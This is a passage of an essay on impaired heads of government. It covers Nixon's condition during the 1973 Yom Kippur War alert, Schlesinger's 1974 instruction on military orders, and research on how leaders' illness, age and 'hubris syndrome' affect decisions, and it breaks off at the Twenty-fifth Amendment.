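Alcohol can make people more reckless or more careful. In 1990 the psychologists Claude Steele and Robert Josephs described its effect as "alcohol myopia". In their account, a drinker takes in less, reacts to whatever is most immediate and obvious, and gives less weight to distant consequences. A drunk man notices an insult but gives little thought to what will happen if he throws a punch. Alcohol should therefore change behavior most when someone has both a strong impulse and a good reason to resist it. Some experiments have also found that it can make people more careful than usual when a danger is the most obvious thing in front of them.

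A drunk president reading a threatening letter might focus on the threat and neglect how the other side would respond to his reply. If his generals had just described the likely casualties, he might instead be cautious.

Alcohol, like opioids, is dangerous to combine with barbiturates. Fatigue adds to alcohol's effect, so someone who has slept badly may slur his words after an amount that would normally do little. Alcohol also disrupts sleep later in the night, which leaves the drinker more tired the next day. Someone listening to Nixon on the telephone could not easily have told whether he had drunk a lot of whiskey or had combined a little with a sleeping pill after a week of poor sleep.

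### The call from Downing Street

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973. Nixon and Kissinger discussed the war by telephone on the evening of October 11. Haaretz's *When a Loaded Nixon Confused Syria and Egypt During Yom Kippur War* (2019) describes a muddled remark Nixon made during the call. Kissinger's deputy, Brent Scowcroft, later called to say that British Prime Minister Edward Heath wanted to speak to Nixon within 30 minutes. "Can we tell them no? When I talked to the President he was loaded," Kissinger answered, according to the Office of the Historian's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation Between Secretary of State Kissinger*.

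This is strong evidence, because Kissinger was talking privately to a colleague and had no reason to invent it. But he was judging from an earlier conversation. Haaretz puts the two calls half an hour apart, while CBS News puts the British request just before 8 p.m., which would make the gap more than an hour.

Putting Heath off did little harm. Kissinger offered to take the call himself and said that Nixon would be available in the morning. In the same short conversation, he and Scowcroft agreed to send Israel two Phantom fighters a day, and at least six in all. Nixon had already agreed to replace Israel's lost aircraft, so they were only setting the schedule. The timing was still alarming, because Vice President Spiro Agnew had resigned the day before over corruption charges, and the Twenty-fifth Amendment's procedure for taking power from an unwilling president requires a vice president.

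Nixon was still able to make clear decisions during the war. On October 14 Kissinger hoped to end the military airlift to Israel the next day and use commercial planes instead. Nixon, whom Kissinger had thought too drunk for a telephone call three days earlier, overruled him. Nixon argued that critics would blame them as much for three planes as for 300, and he gave the clear order that his advisers had needed for a week. The Pentagon's official history, the OSD Historical Office's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, says he understood the problem far better than Kissinger did.

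### The night of October 24

By October 24 a ceasefire had broken down and Israeli forces were surrounding Egypt's Third Army, about 20,000 men. At home, Nixon had just ordered the firing of Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate, and members of Congress were calling for Nixon's impeachment. The times below come from the Pentagon history. DEFCON is the American military's five-level readiness scale, from 5 (normal) to 1 (highest).

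| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:05 p.m. | The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, tells Kissinger that Moscow will support sending Soviet and American troops to enforce the ceasefire |
| Soon afterwards | Nixon telephones Kissinger in great distress and says that his enemies want to kill him; Kissinger does not mention Dobrynin's call |
| 9:35 p.m. | Dobrynin reads out a letter from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who threatens to consider acting alone |
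| 9:50 p.m. | Kissinger asks Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, whether to wake Nixon; Haig says no |
| 10:20 p.m. | Kissinger tells Haig that he has not spoken to Nixon, who "would just start charging around" |
| About 10:40 p.m. | Seven officials meet in the White House Situation Room |
| 11:41 p.m. | Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, orders American forces worldwide to DEFCON 3 |
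| After midnight | The officials send an aircraft carrier into the Mediterranean and recall 75 B-52 bombers from Guam |
| 5:40 a.m. | A reply to Brezhnev reaches the Soviet embassy in Nixon's name |
| 8 a.m. | Kissinger briefs Nixon, who approves what the officials have done |

Nixon later claimed the decision as his own. In his memoirs, quoted by the Nixon Foundation (2014), he wrote that he told Haig the situation called for action, "even the shock of a military alert". On October 26 he told reporters that he had ordered the alert shortly after midnight, but Moorer had already sent it out by then. Haig wrote that Nixon waved him off, saying "You know what I want, Al; you handle the meeting", but admitted that Nixon had not specifically ordered an alert. James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, recalled in 2007 that Haig kept leaving the meeting and coming back with the president's decisions.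 The OSD Historical Office concludes that either Haig was pretending to consult Nixon or Schlesinger misremembered.

The telephone transcripts are better evidence than any of these memories. They show that 20 minutes before the meeting, Kissinger had not consulted Nixon and did not want to. Haig could still have spoken to Nixon after that, but even by Haig's account the president did little more than nod.

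It is less clear that Nixon was drunk. The historian Jussi Hanhimäki writes that he was depressed, had been drinking and was in no condition to make informed decisions. Another historian, Robert Dallek, only asks whether Nixon was on sedatives. In the calls that the Pentagon history quotes from that night, Kissinger and Haig worry about his agitation and do not mention drink. The best evidence suggests that Nixon was too distraught to take part on October 24, and the evidence of drinking is stronger for October 11.

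### Dangerous gap or working staff?

The officials did their job well in several ways. The meeting included the defense secretary, the director of the CIA and the country's top military officer. They had evidence beyond the letter, since seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert and Soviet transport planes had suddenly stopped carrying supplies, perhaps to make room for troops. The news agency JTA reports that declassified CIA briefings also show suspicions of a Soviet nuclear delivery to Egypt. The officials also challenged one another. When Kissinger suggested that Soviet intervention might be a reason to tell Israel to attack the Third Army, Moorer warned that this would give Moscow an excuse to go further. The next day Egypt withdrew its request for Soviet troops and the UN Security Council passed a new ceasefire resolution.

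But the officials had misread Brezhnev, who had added the threat himself as a bluff. The Soviet government had no serious plan to intervene. Russia Matters' *Brezhnev and Nixon* summarizes an argument that Soviet conduct was bad crisis management. Kissinger and Schlesinger thought Moscow was taking advantage of a president crippled by Watergate, though the Kremlin barely understood the scandal. When Brezhnev learned of the alert, he wondered whether Nixon's nerves had given way and decided to let him cool down, although Nixon himself was probably asleep. Brezhnev's restraint did at least as much as the officials' judgment to keep the crisis from escalating.

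Kissinger also had too much control. A member of his staff joked that the main participants were "Kissinger, Kissinger, and Schlesinger". The National Security Archive's *Kissinger Gave Green Light for Israeli Offensive Violating 1973 Cease-Fire* (2003) documents that he had secretly encouraged Israel to keep fighting past the ceasefire deadline, which helped cause the crisis he was now managing. Schlesinger did not know this. An alert president might have asked why the ceasefire had failed, although Haig remarked two days later that Nixon got everything he knew about the Middle East from Kissinger.

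A healthy Nixon would probably have ordered something similar, since he approved the alert in the morning and boasted about it afterwards. His absence would have mattered more if the crisis had continued. The officials could raise the readiness of American forces without him, but only he could order the use of nuclear weapons. If Soviet troops had landed and started fighting Americans, the officials would have had to wake Nixon, whom they considered too upset to attend a meeting.

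On October 26 Nixon told reporters that this had been the most difficult crisis since the Cuban missile crisis and that Brezhnev's letter had left very little to the imagination. Kissinger thought Nixon had humiliated Brezhnev to save himself, and asked Haig to repair the damage. At 8:04 that evening Haig told Dobrynin that the president's remarks were "very much overdrawn" and that he had told Nixon the same thing, according to the National Security Archive's *Telcon General Haig / Amb. Dobrynin*. Nixon's aides had earlier covered for his absence, but this time he was awake and making a political calculation, and they were correcting remarks they thought unwise.

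### Schlesinger's instruction

Nixon announced on August 8, 1974, that he would resign, and Gerald Ford, who had replaced Agnew as vice president, took over the next day. On August 25, according to TIME's *An Anonymous Trump Official Claims Insiders Are ‘Thwarting’ Him*, The New York Times reported that Schlesinger and General George Brown, Moorer's successor, had kept unusually close control over military orders in Nixon's last days. A senior Pentagon official told the newspaper that Schlesinger had feared that Nixon or an aide might contact military units directly to block the "constitutional process", but the official called the concern hypothetical. Ford was stunned to learn that Schlesinger was the source of such reports, according to the OSD Historical Office's *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense*.

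Schlesinger's accounts of what he had said differed. In one, he told the military to send him any White House order that came "other than through me", and not to act on it. In another, which Blaine Taylor quotes in a popular history article, he told Brown in July 1974 that every White House order had to come to him immediately. In later retellings, which emphasize nuclear weapons, Schlesinger insists that he or Kissinger clear the president's orders. Military orders normally passed from the president through the defense secretary, so asking to see the ones that bypassed him only enforced the rules, whereas requiring his clearance would have given him a veto over the president that he did not have by law.

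Brown spoke calmly about the episode, saying that any order to troops had to go through a Pentagon command center, that he would hear of it within two minutes and that he would be in Schlesinger's office 30 seconds later. If so, the normal system would have caught a rogue order and the instruction added little. But Admiral James Holloway, the head of the Navy, recalled that Brown's hands shook as he read the Joint Chiefs a request from Schlesinger that none of them carry out an order unless all of them agreed. Taylor gives no source for these quotations, which is a reason for caution, but Holloway had no obvious motive to embarrass Brown.

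The historian Stanley Kutler thought the whole story was a myth. In History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media*, he argued that Schlesinger was its only source, that no document or other official supported it, and that the press had kept repeating it, even in Schlesinger's obituaries. When Kutler interviewed officers in the 1980s, Moorer called a message from Schlesinger "ridiculous", and General Bruce Palmer found it insulting. But Kutler was asking them about messages sent as Ford took office, so their anger is not evidence about what Schlesinger told Brown in private. And if Holloway's recollection is genuine, Kutler was wrong that nobody else supported the story.

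### What is on paper

Kutler describes three messages to commanders, none of which contains the instruction. Brown sent one on August 8. Two more went out under Schlesinger's name on August 9, promising Ford the military's loyalty and passing on Ford's thanks.

Brown read his message aloud at a meeting on August 9. As summarized in the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Washington Special Actions Group Meeting*, it told commanders to be more diligent, to use extreme caution wherever they might seem provocative, and to report back to him. The military had canceled some risky reconnaissance flights as a result. Kissinger praised the message but wanted the flights to resume that afternoon, so that no foreign government would notice any unusual concern. The minutes do not reproduce the full message, so it may have contained more, but they record no mention of improper orders from the White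 House.

The notes that Holloway remembered Brown reading from would be much better evidence, but Kutler knew of no such document. According to TIME, some journalists argue that Schlesinger could not have risked writing the instruction down. That is reasonable, but the story still depends on recollections.

On August 9 Ford received a briefing on the nuclear war plan and sent Schlesinger a memorandum putting into effect instructions for using nuclear weapons in an emergency. The State Department traces these procedures to President Eisenhower. There was therefore a lawful way to set rules for nuclear orders, and it required the president's approval.

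### Was Nixon dangerous, and could anyone have stopped him?

Popular versions of the story claim that Nixon was impaired, that he was likely to give a dangerous order, and that Schlesinger's instruction would have stopped it. *'Pulling a Schlesinger'* (Coontz, 2021), for example, describes Nixon as drunk on his last day in office and credits Schlesinger and Kissinger with making sure he could not launch a strike.

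Nixon was probably impaired at times in 1974, though the evidence is patchy. Joseph Laitin, a government spokesman, said that a wild-eyed Nixon knocked him over that spring while running down a White House staircase, with Secret Service agents chasing him. The much-quoted remark that the president was "like a madman" is from an earlier period. *Nixon's final, frightened days in the White House*, a 1976 newspaper account, apparently attributes it to Kissinger, speaking before he became secretary of state in September 1973.

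Some evidence also shows that Nixon was composed near the end of his presidency. On August 7, 1974, three Republican leaders told him that his position in Congress was gloomy. Senator Hugh Scott said afterwards that Nixon had been serene and in entire control of himself, and Representative John Rhodes said he was in good health and good spirits. Their comments appear in a White House news summary published by the Nixon Library. Both men had good reason to reassure the public, but their description is hard to reconcile with a president who was constantly drunk or raging.

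The evidence that Nixon was likely to order something dangerous is weaker. He reportedly said that he could pick up a telephone and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes. The remark described his powers, and he had long thought it useful for enemies to believe he was slightly mad. There is slightly more evidence behind the worry about troops. According to Kissinger's memoirs, Haig told him on August 2 that the 82nd Airborne Division might have to be put around the White House. Kissinger called this nonsense, and Haig agreed. Schlesinger worried that the head of the Marines, General Robert Cushman, who had once worked for Nixon, might send men if Nixon asked. Kutler found no evidence that Nixon or his staff had even considered using force, although Haig's remark suggests that someone had at least raised the idea. Schlesinger was reasonable to guard against an unlikely order that could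 do enormous harm, but his precautions are not evidence that Nixon would have given it.

Whether the instruction would have worked depends on what Nixon ordered. Moving troops takes hours and involves many officers, so one of them would have had time to call Brown. But Nixon could have dismissed Schlesinger and looked for someone more obedient. He had done much the same in October 1973, when the attorney general and his deputy refused to fire Cox and the next official in line agreed.

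A nuclear order would have been much harder to stop. The system was built to carry one out within minutes, and officers were trained to check whether an order was authentic, not whether it was wise. Nothing in the messages Kutler describes suggests that Schlesinger's instruction reached anyone below the Joint Chiefs, and an officer who had never heard of it could not have followed it. Keeping the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike away from Nixon may have been more effective. The journalist Garrett Graff, quoted by Coontz, reports that it stayed at the White House when Nixon left for California on his last morning in office.

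### Resistance by aides

Officials who doubt a president's judgment can stall, ask for confirmation, involve more people or quietly refuse, all within minutes and without proving that the president is ill. If Nixon had ordered an unprovoked nuclear attack in August 1974 and Schlesinger had blocked it, few people would now object.

But the law did not give Schlesinger that power, and nobody had elected him. An official who merely dislikes a policy can use the same methods. Schlesinger was already feuding with Kissinger and had told his staff in June 1974 to accept no guidance from the State Department on any subject. If he had held up an order that summer, outsiders would have struggled to tell whether he was protecting the Constitution or trying to win a policy dispute. Ford called his conduct "inexcusable", partly because talk of illegal action by commanders insulted officers who had done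 nothing wrong.

When aides work around a president, they also hide the problem from those who could deal with it lawfully. After the alert of October 1973, Schlesinger told reporters that Nixon had been in complete command all evening. Nixon kept his authority over nuclear weapons for another nine months, and Congress and the public had no official account of how distraught he had been.

The narrower version of Schlesinger's instruction is easier to defend because an officer who checks that an order is genuine and came through the proper channel is following the rules. The check may also allow a few minutes for second thoughts. If the officer instead waits for the defense secretary's permission, the secretary gains a power that belongs to the president.

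General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, faced a similar choice in January 2021, after supporters of President Donald Trump attacked the Capitol. He reviewed the procedure for nuclear orders with senior officers and told them to make sure he was involved. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, quoted by Coontz, called this "pulling a Schlesinger". Milley's legal position was weaker than Schlesinger's because the chairman advises the president but is not in the chain of command. Milley told a Senate committee in September 2021 that he had not tried to insert himself into that chain.

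## How common impairment is and whether it changes outcomes

Researchers have to study many leaders to learn how common impairment is and how often it changes what a government does, because famous cases such as Wilson's and Eden's cannot show either. Such studies suggest that illness in office is common. The evidence that it makes national outcomes worse is much weaker, partly because hardly anyone has measured the quality of decisions in crises.

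### Counting mental illness in presidents

In 2006 the Duke University psychiatrists Jonathan Davidson, Kathryn Connor and Marvin Swartz published a study of 37 US presidents, ending with Nixon. Davidson drew the material from biographies and all three then analyzed it, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Study posits presidents had mental illness* (2006). Duke Today's *An Old Paper on Presidential Mental Health Gets New Attention* (2018) lists the three criteria they applied: the symptoms had to fit the definition of a disorder, persist, and alter the president's personality, relationships or capacity for work in a way that other people noticed and treated.

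Eighteen presidents (49%) met the criteria at some point in their lives, and ten (27%) did so while in office. Depression was the most common diagnosis, affecting about one in four. BBC's *The mental rigours of being US president* reports that the depressed presidents included James Madison and Wilson, that John Adams and Theodore Roosevelt were diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and that Thomas Jefferson and Ulysses Grant struggled with social anxiety.

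Davidson and his colleagues thought that in most of the ten cases the disorder "probably impaired job performance", as quoted in History News Network's *Presidents & Their Medical Conditions*. One case was Franklin Pierce, whose son died in a railway accident just before Pierce's inauguration in 1853. People who knew Pierce said he was no longer the man who had won the election, which is the kind of before-and-after comparison needed to answer the third question of the four-question test. The evidence is weaker for William Howard Taft. Davidson and his colleagues link the political "drift" of his presidency to overeating under stress, which led to severe obesity and sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Sleep apnea can make someone drowsy in meetings, but "drift" is a political judgment that critics have also made about presidents who slept well.

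Swartz told Duke Today that presidents have mental illnesses about as often as the general public, and that nobody can infer unfitness for duty from a diagnosis. The comparison with the public is rough because researchers estimate the public's rate by interviewing people, whereas a president's biographer works from letters, diaries and gossip. A president who hid his symptoms well would count as healthy, and one who left thousands of letters gives a psychiatrist many more chances to find symptoms. The psychiatrist Ken Duckworth told WGBH (2017), a Boston broadcaster, that a diagnosis should take an hour and a half with the patient. Swartz later asked the American Psychiatric Association's ethicist whether the study had broken the rule against diagnosing people from afar. The ethicist replied that the study should not have made diagnoses, but that it had qualified its conclusions well enough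 to be acceptable.

The total also depends heavily on where researchers set the threshold. An earlier study of 46 statesmen and national leaders, also based on biographies, found that only 15.2% showed no psychopathology. *Mental health of UK Members of Parliament in the House of Commons* cites that result beside the presidential one, but surveys living politicians, which is a more direct approach. It also describes an informal 2008 survey by Parliament, in which one in five members reported personal experience of a mental health problem and one in three said stigma discouraged openness. Surveys have their own bias, since members who fear the stigma may not admit to an illness.

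Physical illness is common too. Barr and Pappas count at least six presidents between 1880 and 2020 who had a severe health crisis before a national election. In a study publicized by the University of Otago, Nick Wilson, George Thomson and Matt Boyd looked at 51 dead leaders of countries with nuclear weapons. Eight had died of chronic disease in office, and health may have contributed to the departure of another 15, for a total of 45%. The study does not show for how many days, or in how many crises, any of these leaders was unable to think clearly.

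### Do individual leaders matter?

Impairment can change a country's fortunes only if it matters who leads the country. This is hard to test because leaders often lose power when things are already going badly, and a recovery under the next leader might have happened anyway. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore studied leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths should be unrelated to the economy.

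They found 57 usable deaths between 1945 and 2000. For each one, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death with growth in the five years after it, leaving out the year of the death itself. Growth always fluctuates, so they asked whether it changed more than usual for that country. They squared each change, divided it by the squared change that ordinary fluctuations would produce, and averaged the results. The average, called J, should be about 1 if leaders make no difference. It was 1.312. The size of a leader's effect then follows from a short formula:

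effect² = (J − 1) × (standard deviation of yearly growth)² / years compared

Growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so the square of the leader effect is 0.312 × 0.06² / 5, or about 0.00022. The square root is 0.015. Replacing an average leader with one who is one standard deviation better would therefore add about 1.5 percentage points to growth every year, a very large effect. Chance alone would produce a J this high about 6% of the time. For a second test, which makes fewer assumptions, chance would produce a result as strong as the one found 1.7% of the time. When Jones and Olken pretended that each leader had died five or six years earlier, J was not unusual.

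The whole effect seems to come from autocracies. J was 1.621 for the 29 autocrats and 1.000 for the 22 leaders of democracies. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest in countries without political parties. Mozambique's growth rose from −7.7% a year to 2.4% after Samora Machel died in a plane crash in 1986. If institutions limit the harm a bad leader can do to an economy, they probably also limit the harm a sick one can do. However, a president who needs the legislature to pass a budget may face far fewer constraints when ordering a military strike, so the result for democracies may not extend to crises.

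The study found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, but wars are rare enough that it could have missed a change. Later work by the same researchers on assassination attempts found that successful assassinations affected the intensity of small conflicts, and that killing an autocrat tended to move the country toward democracy (Kellogg School of Management, 2008).

This evidence bears only indirectly on illness, because leaders also differ in ideology, skill and honesty. But many of the 57 leaders died of heart disease or cancer and were presumably ill for some of the five years before their deaths. If illness had badly damaged their governing, growth should on average have picked up after they died. The average change was −0.10 percentage points, which is close to zero, and a leader's age did not predict the change. *Leader Value Added*, a later study, adds that even if leaders matter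 in general, we can infer little from that about what any particular leader contributed.

### Do ill leaders govern worse?

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018) provide the most direct test in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*. They recorded the cause of death of 1,048 leaders who died in office or within ten years of leaving it, and attributed 446 of the deaths to chronic illnesses such as cancer. They then scored each leader's year in power by how close the leader was to death. The score was 1 in the year of death, one half the year before and one third the year before that, falling to zero for leaders with more than five years to live.

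Economic growth rose as chronically ill leaders approached death, whereas it should have fallen if illness had made them less capable. In the year such a leader died, growth was about 2.2 percentage points higher than the country's record would otherwise predict (95% confidence interval roughly 0.5 to 3.9). There was no clear effect on growth when leaders were dying of other natural causes. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith explain the rise by politics. Supporters stay loyal because they expect future rewards, and a dying leader cannot promise any, so he has to spend more on them now and may also loosen political controls.

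That explanation may be right, but the ill leaders still in office near death may also have been those whom a strong economy kept in power. In the same data, chronically ill leaders close to death were nearly four times as likely as healthy leaders to lose power to domestic opponents, and growth protected leaders from removal. Annual growth is also a crude measure of judgment, since a prime minister with a fever can make a terrible decision about a war while the economy is growing. And many chronic illnesses don't affect the mind, so averaging across all of them could hide a real effect of brain disease.

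Still, the result counts against the broad claim that sick leaders run their countries badly. It also suggests that illness can change events in another way, by changing what other people expect. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite the Shah of Iran, among others, as a ruler whose supporters had little reason to fight for him because he was dying. He kept his cancer secret, though, so most of them could have acted only on a suspicion. Expectations can also protect a ruler. *Alternation through Death* (2018), a study of 160 countries, found that older dictators faced fewer violent rebellions, perhaps because opponents outside the government preferred to wait for them to die. But Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that age made coups and other irregular removals more likely, possibly because insiders want to secure their positions before the ruler dies.

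Better data are becoming available. Smith's *National Political Leaders and Causes of Death* extends the records to January 2022. *Unequal Suffering of War* (2025) covers more than 2,000 leaders from 1875 to 2001, but it is about how combat affected their health, not how their health affected their decisions.

### Older leaders and war

Age is far easier to measure than health, so researchers have studied it more. *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* (Horowitz, McDermott and Stam, 2005) examined more than 100,000 pairings of countries between 1875 and 2002. Older leaders were generally more likely to start military disputes and to escalate them, but the pattern reversed in personalist regimes, where one ruler dominates the state.

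However, voters and parties do not choose leaders at random. A public that expects trouble abroad may prefer an experienced older candidate, so older leaders could preside over more conflicts without causing them. *Leader age and international conflict* (Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager, 2023) addresses this problem by examining very close elections between candidates of very different ages. Countries that narrowly elected the older candidate should otherwise resemble those that narrowly elected the younger one. Those that elected the older candidate were much less likely to enter a military conflict.

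For democracies, the close elections are the better evidence. They make it hard to argue that electing older people leads to war, although they do not isolate age completely, since an older candidate may also have more experience or belong to a more cautious party. Neither study provides much evidence about impairment. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's data, leaders' average age on leaving office was between 56 and 59, well before dementia becomes common.

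### Hubris syndrome

Owen and Davidson attribute hubris syndrome to holding power, especially power held for years with great success and few constraints. *Interview with the Rt Hon Lord Owen* (Bushnell, 2014) lists the syndrome's 14 signs and shows which also belong to established personality disorders.

| Sign | Overlaps with |
|---|---|
| 1. Sees the world mainly as a place to use power and win glory | Narcissistic |
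| 2. Tends to act in ways that will improve his or her image | Narcissistic |
| 3. Cares too much about image and presentation | Narcissistic |
| 4. Talks about current work like a messiah | Narcissistic |
| 5. Treats the nation's interests and his or her own as identical | None |
| 6. Uses the royal "we" or the third person | None |
| 7. Has excessive confidence in his or her own judgment and contempt for advice | Narcissistic |
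| 8. Feels almost all-powerful | Narcissistic |
| 9. Feels accountable only to history or God | Narcissistic |
| 10. Is certain that history or God will approve | None |
| 11. Loses contact with reality, often while becoming isolated | Antisocial |
| 12. Is restless, reckless and impulsive | None |
| 13. Lets moral conviction override cost and practicality | None |
| 14. Is too confident to attend to details, so policy goes wrong | Histrionic |

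The threshold is low for a politician because it requires only three signs, including one of the five with no overlap. Signs 2 and 3 come close to describing the job, so a head of government who also habitually says "we" would meet it.

Owen and Davidson applied the list to a century of American presidents and British prime ministers. Jarrett (2009), in *Are British politicians suffering from hubris syndrome?*, reports that they found hubris syndrome in Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair, among others, and that George W. Bush was the only definite case among the presidents. They did not find it in Clement Attlee, Harold Macmillan or John Major. Hektoen International adds Truman, Eisenhower, Ford and Reagan to those without it. Theodore Roosevelt had some of the traits, but Owen thought he also had bipolar disorder, and the diagnosis is meant for people with no other mental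 illness.

Owen's main example of hubris syndrome is the 2003 Iraq war, when Bush and Blair failed to plan for what would follow the invasion. That failure did great harm. But Macmillan was as overconfident as Eden about Suez, and Owen and Davidson judged that he did not have the syndrome, so leaders can make this kind of mistake without it.

Nobody seriously doubts that power changes some people. *The Psychopathology of Power* (Ghaemi, Liapis and Owen, 2016) separates that claim from the question of whether the change is common and distinct enough to be called a disorder. In a lecture to New York doctors (*Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen*, 2010), Owen joked that defining a new syndrome 40 years after giving up medicine must itself be hubristic. He also acknowledged again that the syndrome's exact relationship to narcissistic personality disorder was unknown.

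In *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, the psychiatrist Jean-Paul Selten (2023) says he would like the official diagnostic manuals to consider hubris syndrome, but he acknowledges that evidence is missing. Psychiatrists normally check a new diagnosis by having several of them interview the same patients and seeing whether they agree, but leaders with hubris syndrome would refuse to take part. Nobody has systematically followed such leaders over time, either. Owen says the syndrome usually fades when leaders lose power, whereas Selten says anecdotes suggest that the lack of self-criticism often persists.

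The best laboratory evidence is that leaders with the supposed syndrome used "we" more often relative to "I" than other leaders did. But the royal "we" is one of the signs that define the syndrome, so the finding is partly circular. Prime ministers may also say "we" more often because they get used to speaking for a government.

Selten proposes a tighter definition. The person must become grandiose, or much more so, after gaining power, and must also become more irresponsible, impulsive, reckless or careless about planning. This is an improvement because it compares leaders with how they behaved before they gained power. Selten suggests testing the idea by following successful young politicians who agree to take part, or by having experts watch heads of government who have held office for more than eight or ten years.

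### Can mental illness help?

Nassir Ghaemi, who wrote the 2016 chapter with Owen, is better known for arguing that some mental illness makes people better leaders in a crisis (summarized by the American mental health charity NAMI, 2016). He says depression makes people more realistic and sympathetic, while mild mania makes them creative and resilient. He thinks mentally healthy leaders do well in calm times but are too optimistic in a crisis.

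His strongest examples are Abraham Lincoln, who suffered from deep depression and led the United States through its civil war, and Winston Churchill, who had depressive spells and saw the danger of Hitler earlier than most of his colleagues. He contrasts Churchill with Neville Chamberlain, whom he considers mentally healthy and therefore too hopeful about Hitler. General William Sherman had a breakdown in 1861 and later became one of the Union's most successful commanders.

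These men show that a history of mental illness is compatible with outstanding leadership. In History News Network's *West Wing Blues*, Davidson similarly concluded from the presidents that people with depression can function at a presidential level, "if not at their best". Saying that illness made these leaders better is a much bigger claim. Mental illness is so common among presidents that many of the great ones would have had it even if it did not help them. Ghaemi also chose which leaders to write about, and readers cannot tell how many depressed leaders who failed in a crisis he left out. Pierce, for one, was deeply depressed and did nothing to stop the country's slide toward civil war.

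Churchill's pessimism is less impressive given his other predictions. In the years when he warned about Hitler, he gave equally dire warnings about self-government for India. A gloomy person will sometimes be right about a danger that cheerful people miss, but will also see dangers that aren't there.

Chamberlain's case shows how easily writers can fit a diagnosis to a known failure. L'Etang suspected that he was physically ill, Owen and Davidson thought power had changed his personality, and Ghaemi thinks he failed because he was too sane.

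### How many errors would impairment explain?

Suppose someone did manage to measure how often leaders make serious errors in crises. The following numbers are invented. Impaired leaders err in 40% of crises and healthy leaders in 20%. In 100 crises, impaired leaders would make 40 errors, but healthy leaders would have made 20 in the same situations, so impairment accounts for the other 20. As a formula:

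share due to impairment = (error rate when impaired − error rate when healthy) / error rate when impaired

Here the share is (0.40 − 0.20) / 0.40, or 50%. Even though impairment doubles the error rate, a biographer who knows only that an impaired leader made a mistake has an even chance of being right to blame the impairment. The share falls quickly as the two rates converge.

| Error rate when impaired | Error rate when healthy | Extra errors in 100 crises | Share due to impairment |
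|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 20 | 50% |
| 40% | 30% | 10 | 25% |
| 40% | 36% | 4 | 10% |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0% |

The calculation assumes that both groups face comparable crises, but impaired leaders may face harder ones, because long, dangerous crises exhaust leaders. If healthy leaders would have erred in 30% of those harder crises, the true share is 25%, half of what the simple comparison gives.

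The formula also assumes that impairment never prevents an error. If illness makes some leaders more cautious and prevents 5 of the 20 errors they would have made when healthy, then impairment must have caused 25 of the 40 total errors, or 62.5%. So if Ghaemi is even partly right, the formula understates the share of errors that impairment causes, because it counts only the net increase in errors.

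Impairment accounts for a smaller share of errors across all leaders, because healthy leaders handle many of the crises. If impaired leaders handled 27% of crises, Davidson's figure for presidents with a disorder in office, then in every 100 crises they would make 10.8 errors and healthy leaders would make 14.6. Impairment would account for 5.4 of these 25.4 errors, or about 21%. The 27% figure is probably too high, because a president who was depressed for one year of his term may have been well when the crisis came.

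To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between rates of 40% and 20%, a researcher would need about 80 crises under impaired leaders and 80 under healthy ones, roughly twice as many in total as Hermann and Dayton collected. If the rates were 40% and 30%, the researcher would need about 360 of each.

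## Detecting, hiding and removing an impaired leader

Nobody has measured how many bad decisions impairment causes, so a government that waits for proof of damage will usually wait too long. It has to act on the leader's condition instead. This requires someone to notice a symptom, a doctor to assess it, and people with legal authority to then hear about it and be willing to hand over power, but all of them have reasons to hold back.

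### From symptom to transfer of power

An impaired leader may not notice the impairment, especially after a stroke or several nights of short sleep. A leader who does notice may keep quiet because disclosure can damage a political career. Thomas Eagleton left the Democratic ticket in 1972, 18 days after his nomination, after the public learned that he had received electric shock treatment for depression.

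The leader's doctor is well placed to notice an impairment but has a duty to keep it confidential, so that patients will tell their doctors the truth. A White House physician is often also a military officer, which makes the patient the doctor's commander in chief. Woodrow Wilson's doctor helped to conceal his stroke. Disclosure is still up to the president, since no law requires presidents to release their full health records, according to ABC News' *Trump’s physician says the president is in 'excellent health'* (2026).

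A promise to publish medical reports does not prevent concealment if the leader's own doctor writes them. François Mitterrand made that promise when he became president of France in 1981. Within months, doctors found that he had prostate cancer that had spread to his bones. His physician, Claude Gubler, signed reassuring bulletins for years, and the public did not learn of the cancer until 1992. Days after Mitterrand's death in January 1996, Gubler published a book that dated the illness to 1981 and gave his own opinion that by late 1994 the president could no longer do his job. French courts banned the book and convicted Gubler of breaching medical secrecy.

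Forcing doctors to report would also have a drawback, because a leader who expects the official doctor to inform on him may hide his symptoms or find a more obliging doctor. Kennedy went to Max Jacobson even though he had several eminent specialists.

Aides see more of the leader than any doctor does, but they usually lose their jobs if he leaves office, and they get used to gradual change. Newcomers can be quicker to notice a problem. When Howard Baker became Ronald Reagan's chief of staff in early 1987, his adviser James Cannon interviewed the White House staff. They described a president who was inattentive and had lost interest in his work, and Cannon advised Baker to consider invoking the Twenty-fifth Amendment. On March 2, Baker, Cannon and two colleagues watched Reagan closely through a meeting and lunch. He was alert and funny, so they dropped the idea.

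The most serious known discussion of Reagan's capacity while he was president ended with an impression formed over lunch. None of the four was a doctor, and one good day is weak evidence about a condition that may come and go. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) notes that Reagan was diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease five years after he left office, though this does not mean he had symptoms in 1987.

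### The Twenty-fifth Amendment

Until 1967 the US Constitution did not specify who could decide that a president was unable to serve. The Twenty-fifth Amendment, ratified that year, provides two procedures.

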